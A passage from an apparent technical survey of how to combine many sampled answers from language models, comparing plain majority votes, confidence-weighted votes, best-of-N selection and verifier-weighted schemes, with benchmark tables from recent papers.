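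This is reasonable advice for a whole benchmark, but it can fail on a close question. The question with answers at 35% and 40% has only about 3.5 effective answers, yet after 100 samples the vote still returns the less common of the two 28% of the time. On such a question, the vote's reliability depends on the gap between the leading answers.

*Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) bounds the number of samples self-consistency needs. Let Δ be the probability of the right answer minus that of the most common wrong one. The paper proves that if Δ is positive, self-consistency is right with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of samples reaches 2 × log(1/δ)/Δ². The dependence on Δ² is unavoidable, because for some questions 1/Δ² samples still leave a substantial chance of error.

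If the right answer has 40% and the wrong one 35%, the bound guarantees 95% reliability with about 2,400 samples, while a normal approximation gives an estimate of about 810. With a gap of 30 percentage points, the bound requires only 67. If the wrong answer leads by 5 points instead, a vote over 810 samples is wrong about 95% of the time.

Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N needs only on the order of 1/Δ samples, but they assume a verifier that scores the correct answer above every other answer. The correct answer then has to appear only once among the samples. If each sample has a 40% chance of being correct, six samples have a 95% chance of including a correct one. The result therefore compares a vote that uses no outside information with a choice made by a perfect judge.

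When a fixed number of samples is divided among many questions, extra samples are most useful on questions where the right answer leads narrowly. Li and Long derive an allocation that concentrates samples on these questions and gives few to those where the vote is already decisive or hopeless. Computing the exact allocation requires knowing the right answers, so in practice one can only approximate it.

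### Asking the model about its own solution

In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) tested weights that a model produces by assessing its own samples, a method they call confidence-informed self-consistency (CISC). They ran it on nine open models with 2 to 123 billion parameters and on four benchmarks covering school maths, competition maths, general knowledge and varied reasoning tasks.

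They compared several scores. One is the average probability per token, which Wang and colleagues had used. Another is the model's stated confidence, given either as a number from 0 to 100 or as a 0 or 1. The score called P(True) is the probability that the model gives to 1 when it is about to write 0 or 1 as its verdict on the solution. Computing P(True) adds only about 20 tokens of prompt and one token of output to each sample.

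CISC turns a score c into a weight proportional to exp(c/T), where T is a constant that Taubenfeld and colleagues tuned on a tenth of the data. A small T magnifies small differences between scores. If right samples score 0.90 and wrong ones 0.88, the ratio of the scores is 1.02, but with T = 0.1 the ratio of the weights is exp(0.2), or 1.22. That is enough for the right answer to win in the 35% and 40% example. As T approaches zero, the answer with the highest-scoring sample wins.

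| Score | Relative gain in accuracy, 5 samples | Relative gain, 10 samples | Equal votes needed to match 10 weighted ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated as 0 or 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 11.1 |
| Stated from 0 to 100 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 14.4 |
| Average probability per token | 1.1% | 0.8% | 14.6 |
| P(True) | 1.6% | 1.1% | 18.6 |

These gains are relative, so for a model that scores 70%, the best weights at ten samples add about 0.8 percentage points. The benefit looks larger when measured in samples, since an equal vote needs almost twice as many to do as well as P(True). Every score gave a smaller gain with ten samples than with five. One likely reason is that small samples often end in ties or near-ties, which even weak evidence can settle.

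The best-calibrated score gave the smallest gain. After a standard adjustment, the confidence stated as 0 or 1 differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 3 points for P(True). Taubenfeld and colleagues explain this with the example of a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones. If it reports 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one, it is perfectly calibrated, but all its answers to the same question get the same weight.

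They therefore propose a different test of a score. It takes pairs of sampled answers to the same question, one right and one wrong, and counts how often the right one has the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. The 0-or-1 statement reached 52.2% and P(True) 62.3%, so even the best of the four scores is weak evidence about which answer in a single pair is right. The four scores ranked in the same order on this test as in the vote.

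### Reading confidence from the tokens

A model's confidence is also visible in its token probabilities. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses them in a method called DeepConf. At each step, the method averages the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the most probable next tokens. The result is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the negative logarithms of the others' probabilities are then large. For example, five tokens with probabilities of 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 3.69, while five at 0.2 each give 1.61.

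A sample's confidence can be averaged over all its tokens, its last 2,048 tokens, or its least confident passages. The last two are meant to catch an error in one part of a solution, which an overall average can hide. DeepConf either uses these values as voting weights or first discards all but the most confident samples.

Fu and colleagues tried this with three open models on four maths contests, and with two of them on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each vote had 512 samples, redrawn 64 times from a pool of 4,096 per problem. The table shows some of the largest gains and all of the losses for the filter based on the last 2,048 tokens:

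| Model and benchmark | Equal votes | Weighted by average confidence | Most confident 10% only, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

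Weighting by average confidence, without discarding any samples, changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points in each of the 14 comparisons, which matches what Wang and colleagues saw with PaLM. The filter raised accuracy in 11 comparisons and lowered it in three, for an average gain of 2.3 points. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to overconfidence on questions that the model gets wrong, and they suggest keeping 90% of the samples as a safer choice. Keeping 90% usually gave about the same accuracy as an equal vote.

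The large gains were measured on few questions. HMMT has 30 problems, so 14.3 points is about four problems, and redrawing samples for the same 30 does not show how the method would do on other problems. The gains may also be overstated because there were several confidence measures and two filters to choose from. Li and Long tested this effect by comparing 25 settings for gpt-4.1-mini on GSM8K and picking the best on one part of the data. A standard 95% upper limit on that setting's error rate was too low on the remaining data in 22.5% of trials, when it should have been too low in about 5%.

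DeepConf reduces token use more consistently than it improves accuracy. Its online version abandons a sample as soon as the sample's confidence drops below a threshold, and stops sampling once the answers largely agree. With the strict filter, it used 44% to 85% fewer tokens on the maths contests than an equally weighted vote over 512 samples, and its accuracy ranged from 0.9 points lower to 7.8 points higher.

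There is less evidence outside contest maths. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) applied DeepConf to models that carry out tasks on websites by choosing one action at a time. With ten samples, the best version completed 43.8% of the tasks in one benchmark, compared with 43.2% for an equal vote.

### When the most confident sample is wrong

Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at overconfidence in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-OSS-120B was more confident in its right solutions than in its wrong ones overall. But on problems that it solved less than 20% of the time, it was more confident in its wrong solutions, with an average confidence of 9.03, compared with 8.79 for right ones. These averages mix different problems, but they suggest that confidence may be least useful on the questions where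 a plain vote most needs correcting.

Choosing the single most confident sample is riskier than taking a weighted vote, because it depends on extremes of confidence rather than averages. A few wrong solutions to hard problems have exceptionally high confidence, and drawing more samples makes it more likely that the pool includes one. With 64 samples, choosing the most confident one lowered GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on HMMT to 68.0%, from 76.5% for one random sample. On LiveCodeBench, the same model's accuracy rose at first as the number of samples increased, then fell sharply.

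Kong and colleagues noticed that in correct solutions to hard problems, the model's confidence tends to start lower and end higher. Their score is the confidence near the end of a solution minus three times the confidence near the beginning. They fixed these settings on one model and one benchmark before trying the others. For GPT-OSS-120B on LiveCodeBench, choosing the sample with the highest score gave 69.7% accuracy, compared with 65.7% for a random sample and 64.5% for the sample with the highest average confidence. The improvement over average confidence came from medium and hard problems. On the easiest third, the new score did slightly worse, at 99.1% compared with 100%.

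The method selects one sample instead of counting votes, so it also works for computer programs, which are rarely identical even when they do the same thing.

A weighted vote can have the same problem if its weights are very unequal. Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *Score × Decoder*, drew 100 samples per MATH-500 problem from two versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, only one of them trained to follow instructions. One of their weights was the probability of the whole solution raised to the fourth power, so a solution twice as probable counted 16 times as much. A single sample could then outweigh all the others, and the vote's accuracy collapsed on the version without instruction training. The best weights came from asking the model whether its own answer was correct.

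Self-assessments can also dominate a vote if someone uses the odds as weights instead of their logarithms. A sample that the model rates 99% likely to be correct has odds of 99, so it outweighs ten samples rated 90%, which have odds of 9 each. With log-odds weights, three samples rated 90% are enough to outvote the one rated 99%.

Cheng and colleagues also found that a better method for picking one sample does not always improve a weighted vote. They inserted a countdown from 50 to 1 as filler text to give the model more computation before its verdict. On the version without instruction training, the choice of filler text changed the accuracy of the top-scored sample by about nine points but hardly changed the accuracy of the weighted vote.

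### Using confidence to decide when to stop

*Dual-Dimensional Consistency* (2026) uses a confidence-weighted vote. To save tokens, it abandons samples whose confidence is low or erratic, and it stops sampling once the leading answer seems secure. Across 25 pairings of five open models with five benchmarks, it was more accurate than an equally weighted vote of 512 samples in 17, equally accurate in three and less accurate in five, while using roughly an eighth of the tokens.

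The results differ a lot between models. Average accuracy rose from 74.8% to 83.4% for Qwen3-4B, but only from 80.8% to 81.4% for the larger Qwen3-8B. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.3%. Tests with parts of the method removed suggest that discarding samples matters more than weighting them. Keeping all the samples lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 6.9 points on MATH-500 and 11.2 on AIME 2025, while replacing the weights in the stopping rule with plain counts lowered it by about two points on each.

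Sampling on MATH-500 also used 2.5 times as many tokens with plain counts as with weights. The paper attributes this to the weights helping to identify good solutions sooner, but the size of the weights may also be part of the explanation. Sampling stops when the calculated probability that the leading answer has majority support exceeds 95%. As written, the formula for this probability adds up confidence values as if they were numbers of votes. Suppose 16 samples split 10–6. With plain counts the probability is 83%, so sampling continues. If each sample has a confidence of 5, well below the averages that Kong and colleagues measured, the formula treats the split as 50–30 and the probability rises to about 99%. Sampling then stops, even though equal weights contain no information about which samples are right.

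## Experiments with votes weighted by a verifier's score

A model's own confidence only weakly separates its right samples from its wrong ones. A separately trained verifier can often do better, and in most experiments a vote weighted by its scores beats a plain vote by a few percentage points. Best-of-N instead returns the sample with the highest score. Whether the weighted vote beats best-of-N depends on the verifier, how often the model is right, and how the scores are converted into weights.

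### Four rules on the same twelve samples

Suppose a verifier gives only four different scores. On old questions with known answers, it gave them in these proportions:

| Score | Share of right solutions | Share of wrong solutions | Likelihood ratio | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30% | 10% | 3 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 40% | 20% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | −1.39 |

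The likelihood ratio of a score is the share of right solutions that get it divided by the share of wrong solutions that get it. Its logarithm measures the evidence in the score, as it did for a monitor's alarm or silence. A score of 0.5 from this verifier is evidence that a solution is wrong, even though it looks neutral.

The model now answers a new question twelve times and gives four different answers:

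| Answer | Samples | Score of each sample | Sum of raw scores | Sum of log-likelihood ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −6.93 |
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.10 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | −1.62 |
| D | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.39 |

Plurality returns A, best-of-N returns B, the sum of raw scores returns C and the sum of log-likelihood ratios returns D. C wins on raw scores because every sample adds to its answer's total, even one that is probably wrong, judging by the verifier's record.

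### A weight with two terms

Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, derive the best rule for this situation. It is a weighted vote in which a sample with score s has the weight

log[P(s | right) / P(s | wrong)] + log[q(m−1)/(1−q)]

Here q is the probability that a sample from the model answers this question correctly, and m is the number of candidate answers. The verifier term is the log-likelihood ratio from the table. The reliability term is the weight that Ai and colleagues derived for a voter with competence q and m options. It adds the same bonus or penalty to every sample's vote.

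In the example m is 4, and the reliability term is zero when q is 25%. Changing q makes the best rule return each of the four answers in turn:

| Probability that a sample is right | Answer with the largest total | Rule above that returns the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | B | Best-of-N |
| 20% to 60% | D | Sum of log-likelihood ratios |
| 60% to 98.5% | C | Sum of raw scores |
| Above 98.5% | A | Plurality |

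So the number of votes should matter more when the model is reliable, and the verifier's opinion should matter more when it is not.

The theorem assumes that samples are independent once the true answer is fixed, and that each score depends only on its own sample and the true answer. It also assumes that the model is equally likely to give any of the wrong answers, which again fails when many samples contain the same mistake.

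### Calibrated weights on 35 pairs of models

Kuang and colleagues tested weighted voting on five language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and seven process reward models, which are verifiers trained to score the steps of a solution as well as its result. Their most successful weight was log(s/(1−s)) − log(b/(1−b)), where s is the verifier's score for a sample and b is a threshold. A sample that scores below b counts against its own answer. They chose b separately for each pair of language model and verifier by trying different values on questions with known answers, using 1,000 questions for MATH and 100 for MATH-500.

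These are average accuracies over the five language models on MATH, with 32 samples per question, for the five verifiers that they report in detail:

| Verifier | Plurality | Best-of-N | Raw-score vote | Calibrated vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM800K-7B | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| Llama3.1-Mistral-8B | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
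| Llama3.1-DS-8B | 57.1% | 58.9% | 59.7% | 61.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-1.5B | 59.2% | 65.3% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

Depending on the verifier, best-of-N scored between 4.4 points below plurality voting and 6.1 points above it. The calibrated vote never scored below plurality voting in these averages. Plurality voting doesn't use the verifier's scores, so its higher figure in the last row must come from different samples or questions.

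Across all 35 pairs, the calibrated vote needed an average of 37.1% of the compute on MATH and 21.3% on MATH-500 to overtake the raw-score vote. The gains in accuracy were smaller. With 112 samples per question on MATH-500, the calibrated vote beat the raw-score vote by an average of 0.8 points for the same five verifiers, on a test set of only 300 questions. Accuracy rises so slowly at that stage that even a small improvement would otherwise take many extra samples.

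Best-of-N still beat the calibrated vote for some pairs of model and verifier. With Qwen-PRM-7B as the verifier, it raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 to 40.0%, compared with 37.6% for the calibrated vote. Plurality voting reached only 29.3%, so Mistral-7B is the kind of unreliable model for which, by the theorem, the number of votes matters little.

The paper's charts include a higher curve labelled "Optimal", which reaches between 61.7% and 68.4% for the verifiers in the table. For this curve, both terms of the weight are estimated separately for each question from the true answers to the test questions, so it shows how much room there is for improvement but is not a usable method.

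Without those answers, estimating the two terms directly worked less well than the simple formula. With Qwen-PRM-7B, for example, the direct estimate reached 60.2% on MATH, below even the raw-score vote. The terms are hard to estimate because the same score can mean different things on different questions, and for most verifiers the estimate of q was off by more than 0.2 on average. Kuang and colleagues checked this explanation by simulating a verifier whose scores followed the same two distributions on every question. The direct estimate then did best, at 57.1%, against 55.8% for the simple formula and 54.9% for the raw-score vote, so the weakness lies in the estimation rather than the theorem.

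The simple formula also worked on other subjects. On questions from 11 fields such as law and physics, the calibrated vote averaged 58.8% accuracy, the raw-score vote 57.7% and plurality 54.6%. Fitting b on one field and using it on the others gave 58.2%. Calibration did little for P(True), the self-assessment that Taubenfeld and colleagues used as a weight. On MATH-500, plurality and the raw-score vote both scored 61.3%, and the calibrated vote scored 62.0%. Best-of-N with the same self-assessments scored 36.7%.

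### Why a low score counts against its own answer

A low score can have a negative weight even when voters are uncorrelated, because the log-likelihood ratio is negative for any score that is more common among wrong solutions than among right ones, such as 0.3 and 0.5 in the example.

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a sample is right as the likelihood ratio times q/(1−q). If c is the resulting probability, the whole weight is log(c/(1−c)) + log(m−1), which is negative when c is below 1/m. A sample therefore counts against its own answer when it is less likely to be right than a random pick from the m candidates.

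Kuang and colleagues also tried weights of the form s − b, with b between −1 and 1. A negative b would have given every sample a positive weight, but the best b was positive for every language model. They cite the same result for their logarithmic formula, but there they only tried b between 0 and 1, so the result means less.

Negative weights can reduce accuracy on hard questions. If every sample scores below b, every answer has a negative total, and the rule tends to return a rare answer because it has the fewest penalties. That is reasonable if the low scores reflect bad solutions. But some verifiers may give low scores to both right and wrong solutions on hard questions, and then each repetition of a right answer lowers its total. A single value of b for all questions cannot distinguish these two cases.

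Kuang and colleagues report negative weights only for low scores, which doesn't mean that the verifier as a whole should have a negative weight. It should if it gave higher scores to wrong solutions than to right ones, or if its noise helped cancel another voter's, as with the correlated scores discussed earlier.

Shu (2026), in *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, says that the original paper found a frequently negative weight on the verifier itself and attributed it to a failure of conditional independence. The original paper supports neither statement. Its theorem assumes independence and still produces negative weights, and the paper's explanation is that a poor solution is evidence against the answer it reaches. The paper lists the independence assumptions among its limitations but does not connect them with the negative weights. Its abstract mentions weighting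 functions that "often assign substantial negative weights", which may have led to the misreading.

### Replacing one vote with a verifier's verdict

Shu's own experiment tests when a verifier's vote makes a panel worse. The panel is seven samples from one model. Shu marks each sample right or wrong against the known answer and takes the majority of the marks. Shu then replaces one of the seven samples with a reply from the verifier, which is usually a different model, and marks that reply the same way. Because the marks require the answer key, this method can be used to study verifiers but not as a voting rule in deployment.

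Replacing one mark can change the majority only if the panel divides four to three. If three marks are right, the replacement removes a wrong one in 4/7 of cases, and the result becomes right if the verifier is right. If four are right, it removes a right one in 4/7 of cases, and the result becomes wrong if the verifier is wrong. The average change in accuracy on these close votes is therefore

4/7 × (narrow defeats on which the verifier is right − narrow wins on which it is wrong) / (all close votes)

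where a win means that the majority of the marks are right. This is an identity, so it reproduces the measured changes exactly:

| Panel and verifier | Close votes | Verifier right on narrow defeats | Verifier wrong on narrow wins | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, checked by DeepSeek-V4-Flash (maths) | 59 | 31 of 33 | 6 of 26 | +24.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checked by GPT-4o-mini (maths) | 51 | 6 of 13 | 16 of 38 | −11.2 points |
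| Doubao-1.5-lite, checked by GPT-5.4 (code) | 36 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 24 | +17.5 points |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code, checked by GPT-4.1-mini (code) | 14 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 11 | −24.5 points |

These changes apply only to close votes, which are a small share of the total. Over all 570 votes in the first maths test, the gain is 2.5 points, and over all 380 in the second, the loss is 1.5 points. The 95% interval for the −11.2-point change runs from −20.9 to −1.2. Shu chose some of the later tests after seeing earlier results. The 14 close votes in the last row come from only nine programming problems.

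Overall accuracy was a poor guide to a verifier's value. GPT-4.1-mini was right 87% of the time, about as often as single samples from the panel it checked, but it was right on only 5 of the 14 close votes. Shu randomly changed some of a strong verifier's right verdicts to wrong ones until its accuracy matched the panel's. The altered verifier still gained 11.5 points on close votes, because its errors were no longer concentrated on the questions that were hard for the panel.

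If replacing one verifier with another lowers a panel's accuracy, that is only weak evidence that the new verifier deserves a negative weight. When GPT-4o-mini checked the stronger model, it sided with the majority in 58% of narrow wins and 54% of narrow defeats. Its agreement therefore made it very slightly more likely that the majority was right, and its best weight was close to zero. The panel lost accuracy because this nearly uninformative verdict received a full vote and replaced a better one. GPT-4.1-mini sided with the majority in 5 of 11 narrow wins and all three narrow defeats, which does point to a negative weight, but these counts are too small to rely on.

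The harm nearly disappeared under ordinary plurality voting, where the verifier contributes its own answer instead of a mark. Adding GPT-4o-mini's answer lowered accuracy on close votes by 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A weak verifier's wrong answer is usually one that no sample gave, so it rarely adds a vote to a rival answer, whereas a wrong mark always counts against the right side. The stronger verifier still raised accuracy on close votes by 15.0 points, compared with 24.2 when it gave marks. Its gain over all votes rose from 2.5 points to 4.2 because more votes, 158 of the 570, were close enough to change under plurality.

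Shu suggests that process reward models may warrant negative weights because they share errors with the models they score. But Shu tested no process reward model, and the likelihood ratio already explains Kuang and colleagues' negative weights more simply.

### What verification costs

A fair comparison has to count the compute used to run the verifier, since that compute could have generated more samples instead. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) studied generative verifiers, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 128 MATH problems, and a version of the same model, trained for verification, checked every solution up to 32 times. For each problem, they then selected the solution with the best average verdict.

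Verification matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions, but needed 8 times as much compute once the checks were counted. Each check could be twice as long as a solution, so 32 checks could use 64 times as much compute as the solution they examined. Beating self-consistency's best result by 3.8% took 128 times as much compute. Verification helped most on the hardest problems, with relative gains of up to 30%. Singhi and colleagues found that as the compute budget grows, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks.

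A verifier that only outputs a score is much cheaper. Montgomery and colleagues trained one with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions from a model with 32 billion. Scoring 32 solutions added about 2% to the compute and took 1.7 seconds, compared with 24 minutes to generate them. A generative verifier that checked each solution twice took another 57 minutes. These are the results with 32 samples:

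| How the answer is chosen | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Plurality | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Best-of-N | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Raw-score vote | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

Pessimistic verification averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for answers with fewer samples. The penalty is 0.5 × ln(N)/(n+1) for an answer with n of the N samples. With 32 samples, an answer that appears once loses 0.87 and one that appears ten times loses 0.16, so an answer that appears only once rarely wins, even with a high score.

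The raw-score vote beat plurality by 0.5 to 2.2 points. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, 2.2 points is less than one problem, but even a small gain is worth having for 2% more compute. With two checks per solution, its most efficient setting, the generative verifier did better only when the total compute budget exceeded roughly the amount needed to generate 35 solutions.

Scores are especially useful when there are very few samples, because two samples that disagree always tie in a plain vote and the scores break the tie. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) describes a lightweight verifier for a compressed model with 7 billion parameters. On MATH-500, a weighted vote over two samples per question scored 72.7%, compared with 70.0% for a plain vote and 71.0% for a single greedy answer.

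*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a different use of a verifier, which either certifies a solution or declines to answer. Checking one problem took about 44,800 output tokens, as many as eight or nine ordinary samples. Over three runs, 92 of the 105 answers it certified were right, or 87.6%. Voting over eight samples per problem, and answering only the 35 problems where the vote was most decisive, gave 29 right answers, or 82.9%. The 4.8-point difference is fewer than two problems per run. The comparison also favors the verifier because it counts only the tokens each method writes. If it also counted the tokens they read, the same budget would allow 19 samples.

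### When best-of-N beats the vote

The raw-score vote beat best-of-N on all four of Montgomery and colleagues' benchmarks. In *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) used a process reward model with 7 billion parameters and found that best-of-N beat the weighted vote on all five of their benchmarks. On problems from AMC12, an American school contest, best-of-N reached 55.2% and the weighted vote reached 48.5% using the same scores.

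The difference probably comes from how often the models were right. One sample from Montgomery and colleagues' model was right 52% to 67% of the time, compared with 40% on AMC12 for the smaller model that Kim and colleagues used. A weighted vote over many samples favours the answer with the largest product of frequency and mean score. A right answer that is a third as common as a wrong one therefore needs a mean score three times as high, which is impossible if the wrong answer's mean score is above 0.33. Best-of-N, by contrast, only needs one right sample to have the top score.

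*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that votes weighted by scores can fall short of the best possible result even when the scores are exact and the number of samples is unlimited. Suppose the right answer scores 1 and makes up 10% of the samples, while a partly correct answer scores 0.5 and makes up 40%. Multiplying each score by its share gives 0.1 for the right answer and 0.2 for the partly correct one, so the partly correct answer wins the vote. Best-of-N returns the right answer if it appears in even one sample.

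Calibrated weights can fix much of this. If wrong solutions almost never get a particular score, that score has a very large likelihood ratio, so one sample with it can outweigh many mediocre ones. Kuang and colleagues ran tests on MATH with what appears to be the same pair of models that Kim and colleagues used. The raw-score vote scored 59.9%, best-of-N 62.5% and the calibrated vote 65.1%.

### Verifiers that read all the samples together

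An ordinary verifier scores each sample separately, and a vote then accounts for agreement by counting matching answers. Kim and colleagues trained a small verifier to read the whole set at once. Its input is the solving model's internal representation of every final answer. It can compare answers within and across samples, with a separate channel for samples that reached the same result, and it also receives the share of samples that agree with each answer. It estimates the probability that each answer is right, and the system returns the most probable one. Training, rather than a fixed formula, determines how much agreement counts.

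With 64 samples from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the results were:

| How the answer is chosen | MATH | AMC12 | AIME, 1983–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 73.2% | 44.0% | 35.9% |
| Process reward model, raw-score vote | 73.4% | 48.5% | 38.8% |
| Process reward model, best-of-N | 73.9% | 55.2% | 46.9% |
| New verifier, reading one sample at a time | 72.5% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| New verifier, reading all 64 together | 76.1% | 58.7% | 51.0% |

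The last two rows use the same design, so the gain of 3.6 to 7.1 points comes from seeing the other samples. There was no clear advantage with four samples, but there was a consistent one from 16 onwards. The AMC12 test has 134 problems, so its figures are the least precise.

The joint verifier was also less sensitive to mistakes in grouping equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. On a set of olympiad problems, Kim and colleagues used a coin toss in place of the program that groups answers. The accuracy of a vote weighted by a simple trained verifier fell from 32.1% to 24.6%, about the accuracy of a single sample. The accuracy of a joint verifier trained with the same coin tosses fell only from 34.8% to 33.6%.

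Another way to judge samples together is to show them all to a language model and ask it to pick one. With the same small model as the judge, this method chose the right answer on 35.6% of AIME problems from 16 samples, compared with 46.2% for the joint verifier. It took about 130 seconds per set, while the joint verifier took 0.006. A stronger judge might narrow the gap in accuracy. But the joint verifier needs access to the solving model's internal states, which companies do not normally provide for their commercial models, and Kim and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

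### Weighting many weak verifiers

When several verifiers score the same sample, they are also voters, and one can weight them by their accuracy. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) did this with 33 open reward models and AI judges in a system called Weaver. The weights had large differences to correct for, since the individual verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points.

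Weaver turns each verifier's score into an approval or a rejection and drops the least useful verifiers. It then estimates how often each remaining verifier approves right and wrong responses, mostly without an answer key. If verifiers 1 and 2 approve right responses with probabilities h₁ and h₂ and wrong ones with probabilities f₁ and f₂, and they err independently, they both approve a response with probability

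P(right) × h₁h₂ + P(wrong) × f₁f₂

The left side of the comparison, how often both verifiers actually approve, can be measured from the data. Weaver fits h and f to the observed rates for every pair, much as the competence of three voters was calculated from their agreement rates earlier. It estimates P(right) from a labelled 1% of the data, typically five to ten questions. Bayes' rule then combines the verifiers' votes into a probability that each response is right, and Weaver returns the most probable response. This last step is best-of-N, because Weaver picks a single response without adding up support from other responses that give the same answer.

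The tests used 100 responses per question from Llama 3.3 70B. These are averages over four sets of maths, science and general-knowledge questions:

| How the response is chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First response | 68.4% |
| Plurality | 72.2% |
| Single reward model with the best public ranking | 72.7% |
| Unweighted average of ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

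Averaging ten verifiers equally was worse than using one of them. Weaver scored 18.6 points higher than that average, but the weights don't account for the whole difference, because Weaver also used more verifiers and different ones. When both methods used the same verifiers, Weaver's advantage was between 2.4 and 10.1 points. Adding verifiers also helped less and less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions, although Weaver's estimates assume that such biases do not exist.

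Fitting weights directly to the labelled 1% lowered accuracy by an average of 20.1% compared with fitting them to a full answer key. Weaver may also need more labels than this 1%, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe sorting questions by their observed ratio of right to wrong responses and fitting separate weights for each group. Observing that ratio requires knowing the answers, so any gain from this step would be smaller in practice.

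Running 33 verifiers on 100 responses takes a lot of compute, so the researchers also trained a single model with 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's output. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the compute for verification by up to 99.97%. They trained it on 80% of each set of questions and tested it on the other 20%, so this test doesn't measure how well it would do on a new kind of question.

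## Experiments with several models answering the same question

Different models share fewer mistakes than repeated samples from one model, so a panel of them has more to gain from a vote. But the panel also has to be compared with its best member, because anyone who can run all the models could run only that one. In the experiments below, weighted panels nearly always beat a plain vote among the same models. They beat the best single model by only a small margin, and sometimes did worse.

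### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Ai and colleagues wanted to weight models by accuracy without an answer key. If two models with accuracies x and y err independently, they give the same answer to a question with K options with probability

xy + (1−x)(1−y)/(K−1)

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. Models with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.7 should agree on 64% of four-option questions. One method searches for the accuracies that best reproduce the agreement between every pair of models, much like the earlier calculation with three voters. The other uses a rule called inverse surprising popularity to choose a provisional answer to each question, then scores the models against those answers. Both methods then apply the K-option log-odds weights. Both can overestimate the accuracy of models that share errors, as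 Dawid and Skene's method did with the two copies.

Inverse surprising popularity adapts a rule that Prelec and colleagues designed for human crowds. The original rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people expected. For AI models, the expectation is based on how often a model has chosen answer A in the past when the other models gave the answers they have just given. The inverse rule uses the same calculation but replaces each of the other models' answers with the ones that model did not give.

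In the paper's example, two models are always right, two toss a coin, and the right answer is A. A quarter of the time, both coin-tossers say B and the vote is tied 2–2. The original rule then gives each perfect model a 2/3 probability of choosing A, which is the average of 1 for the other perfect model, which said A, and ½ for each coin-tosser. Each coin-tosser has a ½ probability of choosing A, so the expected total is 2.33 votes. A gets only 2, so the rule picks B. The inverse rule calculates the probabilities as if every other model had given the opposite answer. Each perfect model's probability becomes the average of 0, ½ and ½, or 1/3, and the expected total falls to 1.67 votes. A gets 2, so the rule picks A. Over all cases, the inverse rule is always right, a plain vote with random tie-breaks is right 87.5% of the time, and the original rule is right 75% of the time.

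The inverse rule can be written as a weighted vote. With two options that each model chooses equally often, a model's weight is 1 plus the average, over the other models, of twice its agreement rate with each one minus 1. The perfect models get 1.33 and the coin-tossers get 1. (The original rule subtracts the average instead, so it gives the perfect models 0.67.) If the models agree at least half the time, the weights are between 1 and 2, so among four models they can settle a tie but can't overturn a 3–1 majority. With four options, the largest possible weight falls to 1.33.

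Ai and colleagues simulated four independent models with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on 10,000 questions:

| How the answer is chosen | 2 options | 4 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original surprising popularity | 79.9% | 90.5% | 94.4% |
| Plain vote | 85.1% | 92.6% | 95.5% |
| Best model alone | 90.3% | 89.9% | 90.1% |
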